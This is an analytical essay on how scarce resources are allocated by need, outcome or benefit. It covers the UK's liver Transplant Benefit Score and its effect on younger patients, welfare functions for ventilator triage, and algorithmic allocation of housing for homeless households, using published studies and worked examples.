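Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre usually chose the patient in greatest need. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the groundwork for the new scheme. They fitted one model to survival on the waiting list and another to survival after a transplant. They then simulated, for patients whose data had not been used to fit the models, who would have received each liver if the service had ranked by need, by outcome or by benefit, which is the difference between predicted survival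 with and without a transplant. According to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a 2023 review, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life overall.

The UK judges its scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the waiting list. This is a sensible test, because a scheme judged only by survival after the operation could look successful by choosing healthier patients and letting the others die waiting.

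The actual results were more modest than the simulation suggested. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) compares adults who joined the list before and after the change. The figures are ranges across yearly groups.

| Outcome | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Died or became too ill within one year of joining | 10–11% | 6–12% |
| Died or became too ill within two years of joining | 12–14% | 9–14% |

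Survival 90 days and one year after a transplant did not change significantly, so the new scheme's lower mortality in some years did not come with worse results from the operations. It is hard to say what the scheme achieved, because there was no comparison group, the pandemic fell in the middle of the period, and the UK began sharing livers nationally at the same time as it adopted the score.

Only 2,389 of the 6,623 transplants in the review, or 36%, were allocated through the score's ranking. Super-urgent patients come before everyone else, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to centres, which choose the recipients. The computer also randomly selects one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult list and offers them instead to patients with "variant syndromes", whose illness the usual measures capture badly. These patients are ranked by waiting time.

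### Why younger patients lost out

After 2018, the allocation of livers shifted from younger to older patients. Deaths on the waiting list evened out across ages, and short-term mortality fell. A modelling study published in 2024 examined why, using synthetic data and records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Of the unit's 2,093 patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the list. The study compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49.

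| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MELD | 16 | 16 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups were equally ill by MELD and by the UK's severity score, but the older group had almost twice the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Some older patients could reach a TBS likely to bring an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill first.

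The five-year window explains part of this. The score counts at most five years (1,826 days) of survival with a transplant, and both groups are already close to that limit. A 30-year-old who would live another 30 years gets no credit for the last 25 of them. Because predicted survival with a transplant is almost equal for the two groups, nearly all the difference in TBS comes from predicted survival without one. A score designed to measure benefit therefore works here much like a measure of need, except that age is one of its inputs.

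The predicted survival without a transplant may be wrong. Patients who deteriorate on the list often get a liver, so the records don't show how long they would have lived without it. If centres used to be quicker to transplant younger patients who deteriorated, the data on young patients without a transplant would come mostly from stable ones, and the model would overestimate how long young people can wait. The 2024 study lists biases in waiting-list data and short follow-up as possible limits on the score's accuracy. However, deaths evened out across ages after 2018, which suggests that older patients really had been at greater risk.

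A longer window would narrow the gap, but it would not necessarily put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026) compares patients who had transplants with patients who did not. The survival gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years at 70 and over. The youngest gained less than the middle groups because they lived longer without a transplant. These figures are only a rough guide because they cover survival only up to a fixed horizon, and the people who received livers may have differed from those who did not.

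Critics say that the TBS also disadvantages some patients with liver cancer. The score uses separate models for cancer and other liver disease, and four of its inputs, such as the size and number of tumours, apply only to cancer patients. An error in only one model therefore moves all patients with that diagnosis up or down the list. The official monitoring figures do not show whether this happened. Cancer patients fell from 20% to 17% of adults joining the non-urgent list between 2017/18 and 2024/25, but that share does not measure who then received a liver.

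### Revising the scores

NHS Blood and Transplant has changed the TBS several times. When its statisticians tried to update the models, they got "unexpected results", which they traced partly to the year patients joined the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper for its advisory group, records the agreement to use the most recent group of years, 2013 to 2016, as the baseline instead of the earliest year. It introduced new estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although the effect was statistically significant.

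Those changes kept the same objective, but a full review in 2025 reconsidered it. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute in March. In April, several charities asked for an independent check of the algorithm and a public explanation of how it works, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, so the algorithm's weight on age affects them directly.

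A statement from September 2025, PSC Support's *NLOS*, responds to the review's draft report. According to the charity, the draft recommended:

- a score based on need, with measures such as quality of life as well as the risk of death
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- standard exception points for certain diagnoses, and a single system for cancer and variant syndromes
- a right of appeal, and a tool with which people can calculate their own score

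This would bring the UK much closer to the American approach, including its exceptions. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported in December that the review was complete and that implementation would follow. PSC Support worried about the pace because the service had left some agreed changes undone for more than five years. The policy in force from October 2025 still ranks patients by the TBS.

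The United States still gives priority to the sickest patients. Besides the adoption of MELD 3.0, the main change has been to how geography affects allocation. OPTN (2020) describes a policy, approved in December 2018, that replaced fixed regions with circles around the donor's hospital, within which medical urgency determines who gets the offer. Previously, how ill patients had to be to receive a liver depended heavily on where they lived.

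### Sickest now, or fewest years lived

Like NICE's severity weights, both countries' scores depend on patients' prospects and give no priority to those who have lived fewer years.

Suppose a 35-year-old and a 65-year-old have the median predictions in the Scottish study, and that with a transplant the younger would actually live another 25 years and the older another 12.

| Liver goes to | Younger patient dies at | Older patient dies at |
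| --- | --- | --- |
| the 35-year-old | 60 | 66 |
| the 65-year-old | 37 | 77 |

Maximin applied to length of life favors the younger patient. So does the sum of the two lifespans, which is 126 years if the younger patient receives the liver and 114 if the older one does. The two patients have the same MELD score. Only the TBS ranks the older patient first, although that patient has already lived longer and would gain less from the transplant. It is hard to find an ethical theory that supports this ranking, which results from the score's five-year cutoff.

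The two ideas of "worst-off" conflict more sharply when the older patient is sicker. If the 65-year-old will die this week and the 35-year-old can wait a year, a temporal prioritarian treats the older patient, while a whole-life prioritarian may still choose the younger. In practice, much depends on whether the younger patient will get another chance at a transplant. If so, treating the older patient now may do the younger one little harm, even by the whole-life standard.

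Length of life is also an incomplete measure of how well a life has gone. A 65-year-old may have been ill or poor for decades. PSC Support quotes patients who describe their time on the waiting list as "years lost" and "just existing". Neither score counts this loss unless the illness also raises the patient's risk of death.

People outside medicine seem drawn to both views. In the focus groups for *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation* (2020), participants did not want age to count in itself. They thought younger recipients would usually benefit more, and some argued that children and adolescents should come first because they have had less life. Official policy also differs between organs. In December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children waiting for suitable adult hearts would get much higher priority (The News International, *NHS prioritises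 children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026).

### When the degree of concern depends on conditions

So far, each planner has had a fixed degree of concern for the worst-off. In emergency medicine, that concern often depends on the circumstances. Doctors normally treat the sickest first, but under disaster guidelines they should treat the people most likely to survive. The main goal of New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines was to save the most lives. When Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, the staff first evacuated patients who could walk, and evacuated the critically ill last.

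Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, try to write this switch as a single welfare function. They first show that an obvious solution fails. Suppose a planner has one ventilator, which doubles a patient's chance of survival, and two patients. Without it, one has a 10% chance and the other 50%. The planner is utilitarian if welfare is below 0.4 and Rawlsian otherwise.

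Whichever rule the planner applies, the result implies that it should have used the other. A utilitarian planner gives the ventilator to the stronger patient, so the patients' chances are 10% and 100%. The average is 55%, which is above 40%, so the planner should have been Rawlsian. A Rawlsian planner gives it to the weaker patient, so the chances are 20% and 50%. The minimum is 20%, which is below 40%, so the planner should have been utilitarian.

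The remedy is to require that the welfare level which determines the rule is also the level that the rule produces. In the simplest version, welfare v is the solution of

v = (1 − v) · mean + v · minimum, which gives v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

Almost all the weight is on the mean when v is near 0 and on the minimum when v is near 1. Giving the ventilator to the stronger patient yields 0.55/1.45 = 0.38, and giving it to the weaker one yields 0.35/1.15 = 0.30, so the stronger patient gets it.

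In the general version, the planner takes the lowest weighted sum of utilities across all the sets of welfare weights permitted at welfare level v. This is the average utility if only equal weights are permitted and the minimum utility if all weights are permitted. Echenique and colleagues call the function a "Fan" because its contour lines are straight at low welfare and bend increasingly as welfare rises.

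They prove that a ranking of outcomes has this form, with a set of weights that grows continuously as welfare rises, exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

- Monotonicity: an outcome that is better for everyone is better.
- Strong continuity: small changes in people's utilities do not make the ranking jump.
- Convexity: if two unequal outcomes both beat an equal one, so does any mixture of the two.
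- Mixing invariance: if an unequal outcome is exactly as good as an equal one, so is any mixture of them.
- Increasing inequality aversion: if an unequal outcome beats an equal one, it still does when everyone's utility in both shrinks by the same proportion.

The last axiom is the main ethical assumption. Under the power family used earlier, multiplying all the numbers by the same positive factor never changes a ranking, so inequality aversion is the same in good times and bad. Echenique and colleagues reject this for triage because they think inequality is acceptable for the sake of survival but not in times of abundance. Mixing invariance mainly keeps the formula simple.

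### The tipping point

They apply the function to a hospital with many patients, using the same survival chances. Suppose it has 100 patients and 40 ventilators. The "fair" policy treats the weaker patients first, and the "efficient" policy treats the stronger ones first.

| Weaker patients | Expected survivors, fair | Expected survivors, efficient | Welfare, fair | Welfare, efficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
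| 15 | 58 | 64 | 0.420 | 0.416 |
| 25 | 50 | 60 | 0.385 | 0.400 |

With 15 weaker patients, the planner gives up six expected lives to raise the lowest chance of survival from 10% to 20%. With 25, doing so would lose ten expected lives, and the planner switches to the efficient policy. The switch happens at 17.5 weaker patients when there are 40 ventilators, and at 15 when there are 20. Once there are more weaker patients than ventilators, the planner always chooses the efficient policy, because some weaker patients will be left at 10% under any policy.

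Much of this switch would happen even if inequality aversion were constant. A planner who put a fixed weight of 0.4 on the minimum and 0.6 on the mean would also move from fair to efficient, at about 16.7 weaker patients. With the new function, the tipping point also depends on the supply of ventilators as long as there are enough for all the weaker patients, but in this example that effect is small.

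Using the minimum causes a problem here, as it did with earnings. If one patient will die with or without a ventilator, the lowest chance of survival is zero under every policy, so the formula ranks policies by the mean alone. Real emergencies usually include such patients, so the planner would be utilitarian in good times as well as bad.

Echenique and colleagues also characterise the opposite pattern, in which concern for the worst-off grows as conditions get worse. They cite Indonesia's scholarships for the poorest pupils during the 1997 financial crisis, and the American relief law of 2021, which barred states from cutting funds for poor schools faster than for others. They suggest that people might prefer incomes of $50,000 each to $95,000 and $25,000, but prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. A planner who uses logarithms would choose equal incomes both times. The axioms show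 that each pattern is coherent, so a planner has to choose between them based on the circumstances.

For livers, unlike in triage, greater scarcity seems to strengthen the case for treating the sickest first. Between late March and early July 2020, when the pandemic first strained British hospitals, the UK stopped ranking patients by the TBS and let centres use each liver for any clinically urgent patient. The 2020 review mentioned above also considers the sickest-first principle most reasonable where livers are very scarce, and notes that countries with high donation rates have not adopted it. A likely reason is that many people on a liver list can wait for another organ, whereas a patient who needs a ventilator today cannot wait for the next one, so putting the sickest first harms the others less.

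## Housing for homeless people: ranking by need when places are few

Homelessness services in the United States and Canada also try to put the people in greatest need first, but they have nothing like a blood test to measure need. Many American services use a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which turns a person's answers into a vulnerability score. According to *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), caseworkers in Los Angeles use the score and the answers to decide what kind of housing to match a person with. Many communities set cutoffs on the score. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) notes that such rules make it easy to explain why one person got a place and another did not. But neither the cutoffs nor the points for each answer come from data on how housing affects people.

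The match is also only a recommendation. According to *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022), it can fail because the housing is unavailable or a landlord will not accept the person.

### One place, three principles

Das says that the American homelessness system mostly follows the principle of greatest need, rather than the other two discussed for liver transplants, best final outcome and greatest improvement.

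Predictions for households in St. Louis, from a study described below, show how the three can differ. The table gives the average predicted chance that a household will not return to the homelessness system within two years of a stay in a shelter or in transitional housing, which offers more support.

| Kind of household | Number | After shelter | After transitional housing | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
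| P | 68 | 47% | 51% | 4 points |
| Q | 208 | 58% | 67% | 9 points |
| R | 4,363 | 68% | 74% | 6 points |

If there is one place in transitional housing, it goes to P under the need principle, Q under the improvement principle and R under the outcome principle. If well-being is measured by the chance of staying out of homelessness, a utilitarian chooses Q and a maximin planner chooses P. A prioritarian with a power function chooses P only if ε is above about 3.4, and otherwise chooses Q, so ranking by need requires much more inequality aversion here than most of the philosophers' cases suggested.

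Researchers in other fields have favoured different principles. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 75 papers and found that those on health care and disasters most often aimed to help the most vulnerable, and those on organ transplants to achieve the best outcome. Only about a third of the 75 papers considered ethical issues when choosing the goal.

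### Reassigning households in St. Louis

Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Fair and Efficient Allocation of Scarce Resources Based on Predicted Outcomes*, studied 13,940 households that used homelessness services between 2007 and 2012. They counted a household as re-entering if it asked for help again within two years of leaving, even if it only called the regional hotline and got no further service. Counting only households that received further service in that time would have missed nearly half of those that re-entered.

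| First service | What it offers | Households | Re-entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency shelter | a place to stay for a short time | 4,431 | 43% |
| Transitional housing | up to two years in shared housing, with intensive support | 2,449 | 34% |
| Rapid rehousing | up to two years of help with rent | 844 | 40% |
| Prevention | short-term help for households about to lose their home | 6,216 | 14% |

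The raw rates do not show which service works best, because providers did not assign households at random. The researchers therefore used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict each household's chance of re-entry under every service it could have used. They based the predictions on 35 characteristics, including income, age, disability and earlier hotline calls.

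They then looked for the assignment that would lead to the fewest re-entries. If pᵢⱼ is household i's predicted chance of re-entry after service j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the household gets that service and 0 if not, the program minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ,

with one service for each household and no more households in a service than it actually took that week. The researchers solved this separately for each of 166 weeks, covering 10,043 households.

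The model predicted 2,855 re-entries under the actual assignment and 2,611 under the best one, a reduction of 244, or 8.5%. The article also gives the reduction as 244 households but puts it at 5.57%, a percentage calculated by comparing the 2,611 with the 2,765 households that really re-entered. The 8.5% figure is the like-for-like comparison because both of its numbers are predictions.

### Who would lose from the reassignment

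The reassignment would lower the predicted chance of re-entry for 35% of households, leave 44% in the same service and raise the chance for 21%. It would help many of the households that seemed most in need. Of those already homeless when they came for help, 80% would do better and 10% worse. Households that would gain had an average monthly income of $872, compared with $2,009 for those that would lose. But the households that would lose had more children, an average of 1.4 compared with 0.5.

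Kube and colleagues also tried a version in which no household's chance of re-entry could rise by more than five percentage points. Predicted re-entries went up only slightly, to 2,644, and the share of households that would be worse off fell to 17%. How much this limit matters morally depends on whether the original assignment deserves protection. Providers had offered services to eligible households first come, first served, so the limit partly protects people who happened to call at a good time.

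The outcome measure is a more serious concern. Part of the improvement comes from moving some households from prevention to shelters to make room for others. On average, this raises their chance of re-entry by only three points, while moving households from shelters to prevention lowers theirs by 12. But a family that loses its home, spends a month in a shelter and never asks for help again counts as a success, the same as a family that never lost its home. A planner who cares about the worst-off should count the first spell of homelessness too.

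The estimates could also be wrong if caseworkers knew things about households that weren't in the records. Kube (2023) turned such predictions into priority rules for groups of households, which would be easier for services to apply.

### What members of the public would choose

Kube, Das and colleagues, in *Just Resource Allocation?*, asked people recruited online to choose which of two households should get a place in transitional housing, knowing that the other would go to a shelter. Participants saw whether each household's risk of needing help again was low, medium or high under each option. Of 179 people who received no instructions about what to prioritise, 94 consistently chose the household with the better predicted outcome in transitional housing, and 67 consistently chose the more vulnerable household. The other 18 followed neither pattern.

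The researchers had shown predictions to some participants, chosen at random, in earlier tasks, and this affected their later choices. Among participants who followed a clear pattern, 65% of those who had seen predictions favoured the better outcome, compared with 34% of those who had not. Giving agency staff predicted outcomes may therefore change their priorities as well as inform them.

The two principles would often lead to different choices in practice. In random draws of households from the St. Louis data, using exact probabilities, they favored different households in 34% of choices between two and 63% of choices between five. American policy also reflects both principles, since services are told to put the people at highest risk first but are judged partly by how many people come back for help.

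The participants were not caseworkers, and most were white and male. The study also did not test the improvement principle separately, because with three levels of risk it was hard to distinguish from the others. People who favoured better outcomes were therefore not necessarily utilitarians.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, argue that ranking itself creates large gaps between groups when places are few, even without any bias in the model. They compare two rules. Suppose there are B places and nᵢ people in category i, with categories numbered from the highest priority down. Under strict ranking, the agency serves each category fully before the next, and draws lots in the category where places run out. A person in category i gets a place with probability

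- 1, if there are enough places for categories 1 to i
- (B − n₁ − … − nᵢ₋₁) / nᵢ, if places run out within category i
- 0, if they run out earlier.

Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed share of the places, whatever its size. The probability is

Pᵢ = min( 1, wᵢ · B / (nᵢ · Σw) ),

where wᵢ is the category's weight and Σw the sum of all the weights. If a category has more places than people, the spare places go unused in this simple version.

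The table shows the effect of shrinking the budget. The high-need category has 100 people, all from group A, and the lower-need category has 100, all from group B. The weights are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Places | Strict: A | Strict: B | Ratio | Weighted: A | Weighted: B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 100% | 50% | 2 | 100% | 45% | 2.2 |
| 110 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 77% | 33% | 2.3 |
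| 101 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 71% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 0% | no finite value | 35% | 15% | 2.3 |

Under strict ranking, as the budget falls towards 100, group A's chance stays at 100% while group B's approaches zero, so the ratio between them grows without limit. Under weighted shares, both chances fall in proportion, so the ratio stays the same once neither category has more places than people.

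The ratio grows without limit only if nobody from group B is in the top category. If 10 people from each group were in the other category, the ratio under strict ranking would reach 9 at 100 places and stay there as the number of places fell further. In general, when places are very few, the ratio equals the share of group A in the top category divided by the share of group B in it. Moon and Guha derive this limit in an appendix, although their main text emphasises "explosive" disparities.

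Moon and Guha give an example using Toronto's shelter population in October 2024, and suppose that the city puts families ahead of single adults. Refugee claimants are more likely to be in families, so they get places more often than other people. With places for 5% of the population, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others get one. Moon and Guha put the relative advantage at 26%, although the absolute gap is only about one percentage point. Weighted shares of 70% and 30% reduce the relative advantage to 13%.

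### What the paradox shows about priority

The ratio is a poor guide to whether an allocation is good, though Moon and Guha think it may be closer than the absolute gap to how people experience the system, and they may be right. Suppose the high-need people in the table have a well-being of 10, the others have 40, and a place adds 20 to either. With 101 places, strict ranking houses every high-need person and one other. Weighted shares house about 29 more of the people who are already at 40 and leave about 29 high-need people at 10. Total well-being is the same under both, but every prioritarian, rank-weighted and leximin planner prefers strict ranking, despite its ratio of 100.

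Even an ex ante prioritarian, who cares about people's chances, would rank strictly by need here, because a high-need person who is certain of a place reaches only 30. But if the groups start closer together, for example with the others at 15, an ex ante prioritarian would give high-need people a 63% chance and the rest a 38% chance, so that everyone has the same expected well-being. An ex post prioritarian would still rank strictly by need.

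The ratio also depends on whether one counts people who get a place or people who miss out. With 199 places in the example, strict ranking leaves only one person without a place, and that person is in group B. Since nobody in group A misses out, the ratio of group B's risk of missing out to group A's is infinite, even though nearly everyone has a home.

Strict ranking is harder to defend when the categories measure need badly. A rule that puts all families before all single adults places a single man behind families at less risk than he is. Moon and Guha quote an ethnographer's argument that policies of this kind, though well meant, have made homeless men more desperate. Under strict ranking, growing demand also lowers the chances of only the people in the category where places run out. If one more person joins a higher category, each of their chances falls by 1/n, where n is the number of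 people in the category where places run out.

Moon and Guha say that they do not reject prioritisation, and that first-come-first-served rules or lotteries may be unacceptable when some people's needs are much more acute. Their results are a reason to check who is in the top category, but not to give the worst-off less weight.

### Finding the worst-off

Vulnerability scores can go wrong when people answer the questions strategically. Das mentions reports from Los Angeles of people giving false answers to raise their scores, and suggests auditing some answers afterwards.

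The scores are also proxies. Das notes that services often intend them to show how a household would fare without help, and suggests predicting that directly from administrative records, for example by estimating the household's chance of staying housed. But this would still predict risk rather than the gain from help, so it would place household P above household Q in the first table.

Better data would not remove all the error. The St. Louis model predicted the total number of re-entries almost exactly, but it flagged only 34% of the households that re-entered, and 39% of the households it flagged did not re-enter. The researchers could estimate how many re-entries a policy would avoid much more reliably than they could predict which households would return.

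Errors are most common near the cutoff. In an example from Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo's *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and can screen a fifth of it. Its predictions explain a quarter of the variation in outcomes, and outcomes and prediction errors are normally distributed. A person at the 2nd percentile then has a 58% chance of being screened, compared with 31% for a person at the 20th percentile and 17% for a person at the median, who should not be screened.

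### Better predictions or more places

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues ask whether such an agency should spend money on a better model or on screening more people. They measure success by

V = the share of the worst-off fraction β that the agency reaches when it can screen a fraction α of the population.

The prediction-access ratio is the increase in V from more capacity divided by the increase in V from better prediction. If the ratio is 2, the agency should expand capacity unless doing so costs more than twice as much as improving the model.

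The table applies their normal-distribution formula to an agency looking for the worst-off 15%. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

| Agency | Share screened | R² | Share of the worst-off reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 15% | 0.15 | 32% |
| With a better model | 15% | 0.25 | 38% |
| With more capacity | 25% | 0.15 | 47% |

The extra capacity adds 15 percentage points and the better model adds 6, so the ratio of the two gains is about 2.3. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that for small, equal steps this ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. Most real programmes operate in or near that range.

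Capacity matters even more when it is very small. An agency that can screen 1% of people can reach at most one fifteenth of the worst-off 15%, however good its model. If its model has an R² of 0.15, it reaches about 3% of them. Perfect predictions would raise this to 7%, while doubling capacity instead would raise it to 6%.

Better prediction helps more than added capacity in two situations. The first is when the model explains almost nothing, so a little information helps a lot. The second is when the model is nearly perfect and capacity exactly matches the number of people in need, so only the remaining errors keep the agency from reaching all of them.

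The study tested this on German records of about 554,000 spells of unemployment, using a model with an R² of 0.15 to predict which jobseekers would be out of work longest. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year. Screening a quarter of jobseekers reached 56% of these cases, and reaching three quarters of them would require screening about 40%. A decision tree with four levels, which fits on one sheet of paper, reached 1–8% fewer of the long spells than the complex model.

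The analysis treats it as harmless to screen someone who turns out not to be badly off, which is reasonable for an interview with a caseworker. A flat costs far more than an interview, so a ratio of 2.3 could easily be too low to justify building more flats instead of improving the score. V also counts everybody below the line equally, whereas a prioritarian would give more credit for finding the person at the 2nd percentile than the person at the 14th.

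### When neighbourhoods are enough

A planner can also skip individual predictions and direct money to the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model where welfare runs from 0 to 1 and a treatment adds a fixed amount δ, capped at 1. Predicting everyone's welfare uses up part of the budget. Without those predictions, the planner ranks units, such as school districts, by the share of their members who are too well off to get the full benefit.

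In the simplest case, the units are evenly spread around an average share ρ, and the planner treats everyone in the chosen units. The money then achieves at least this fraction of its greatest possible effect:

1 − ρ + g · ρ · (1 − B/C),

where g measures inequality between units, B is the budget and C is the cost of treating the whole population. With ρ = 0.5, g = 0.8 and a budget for a tenth of the population, the fraction is 0.86. Even perfect predictions are then worth buying only if they cost less than 14% of the budget. If g is 0.2, the guaranteed fraction falls to 0.59, and predictions could be worth much more.

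Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with household incomes in school districts, assuming that predictions cost a fifth of the budget and that schools can avoid treating their best-off 30%. Targeting districts did better in the Los Angeles area, where districts differ greatly from one another, and predicting individual incomes did better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

The claim that prediction is unnecessary when inequality is high assumes that the planner maximises a plain sum of welfare, so moving someone from 0.05 to 0.35 counts the same as moving someone from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose treatment raises a person's welfare by 0.3, and a planner can either treat 100 people at 0.4 in a poor district or pay for predictions and treat 80 people at 0.05 wherever they live. The plain sum favours treating the district, by 30 to 24. Summing the square roots of welfare, which gives priority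 to the worst-off, favours using predictions, by 29 to 20. The claim therefore does not carry over to a planner with that priority, who cares which poor people the programme reaches.

The costs are also open to dispute. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) notes that the assumptions suit some settings, such as funding schools that then choose which pupils to help, and compares the two approaches using high-risk properties in different neighbourhoods. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* extends the model to cases where privacy rules limit the data. In simulations with 10,000 people, *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that allocating early with worse predictions can be better than waiting for more data when inequality is high or the budget is large.

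Better risk scores may still help homelessness services, since Kube and colleagues report that existing tools do not reliably separate high-risk households from low-risk ones. But in their St. Louis data, better assignment alone could achieve little. The model predicts that 25% of households would still have returned to homelessness services if each had received the service that suited it best, with no limit on places, compared with the 28.6% who did return.
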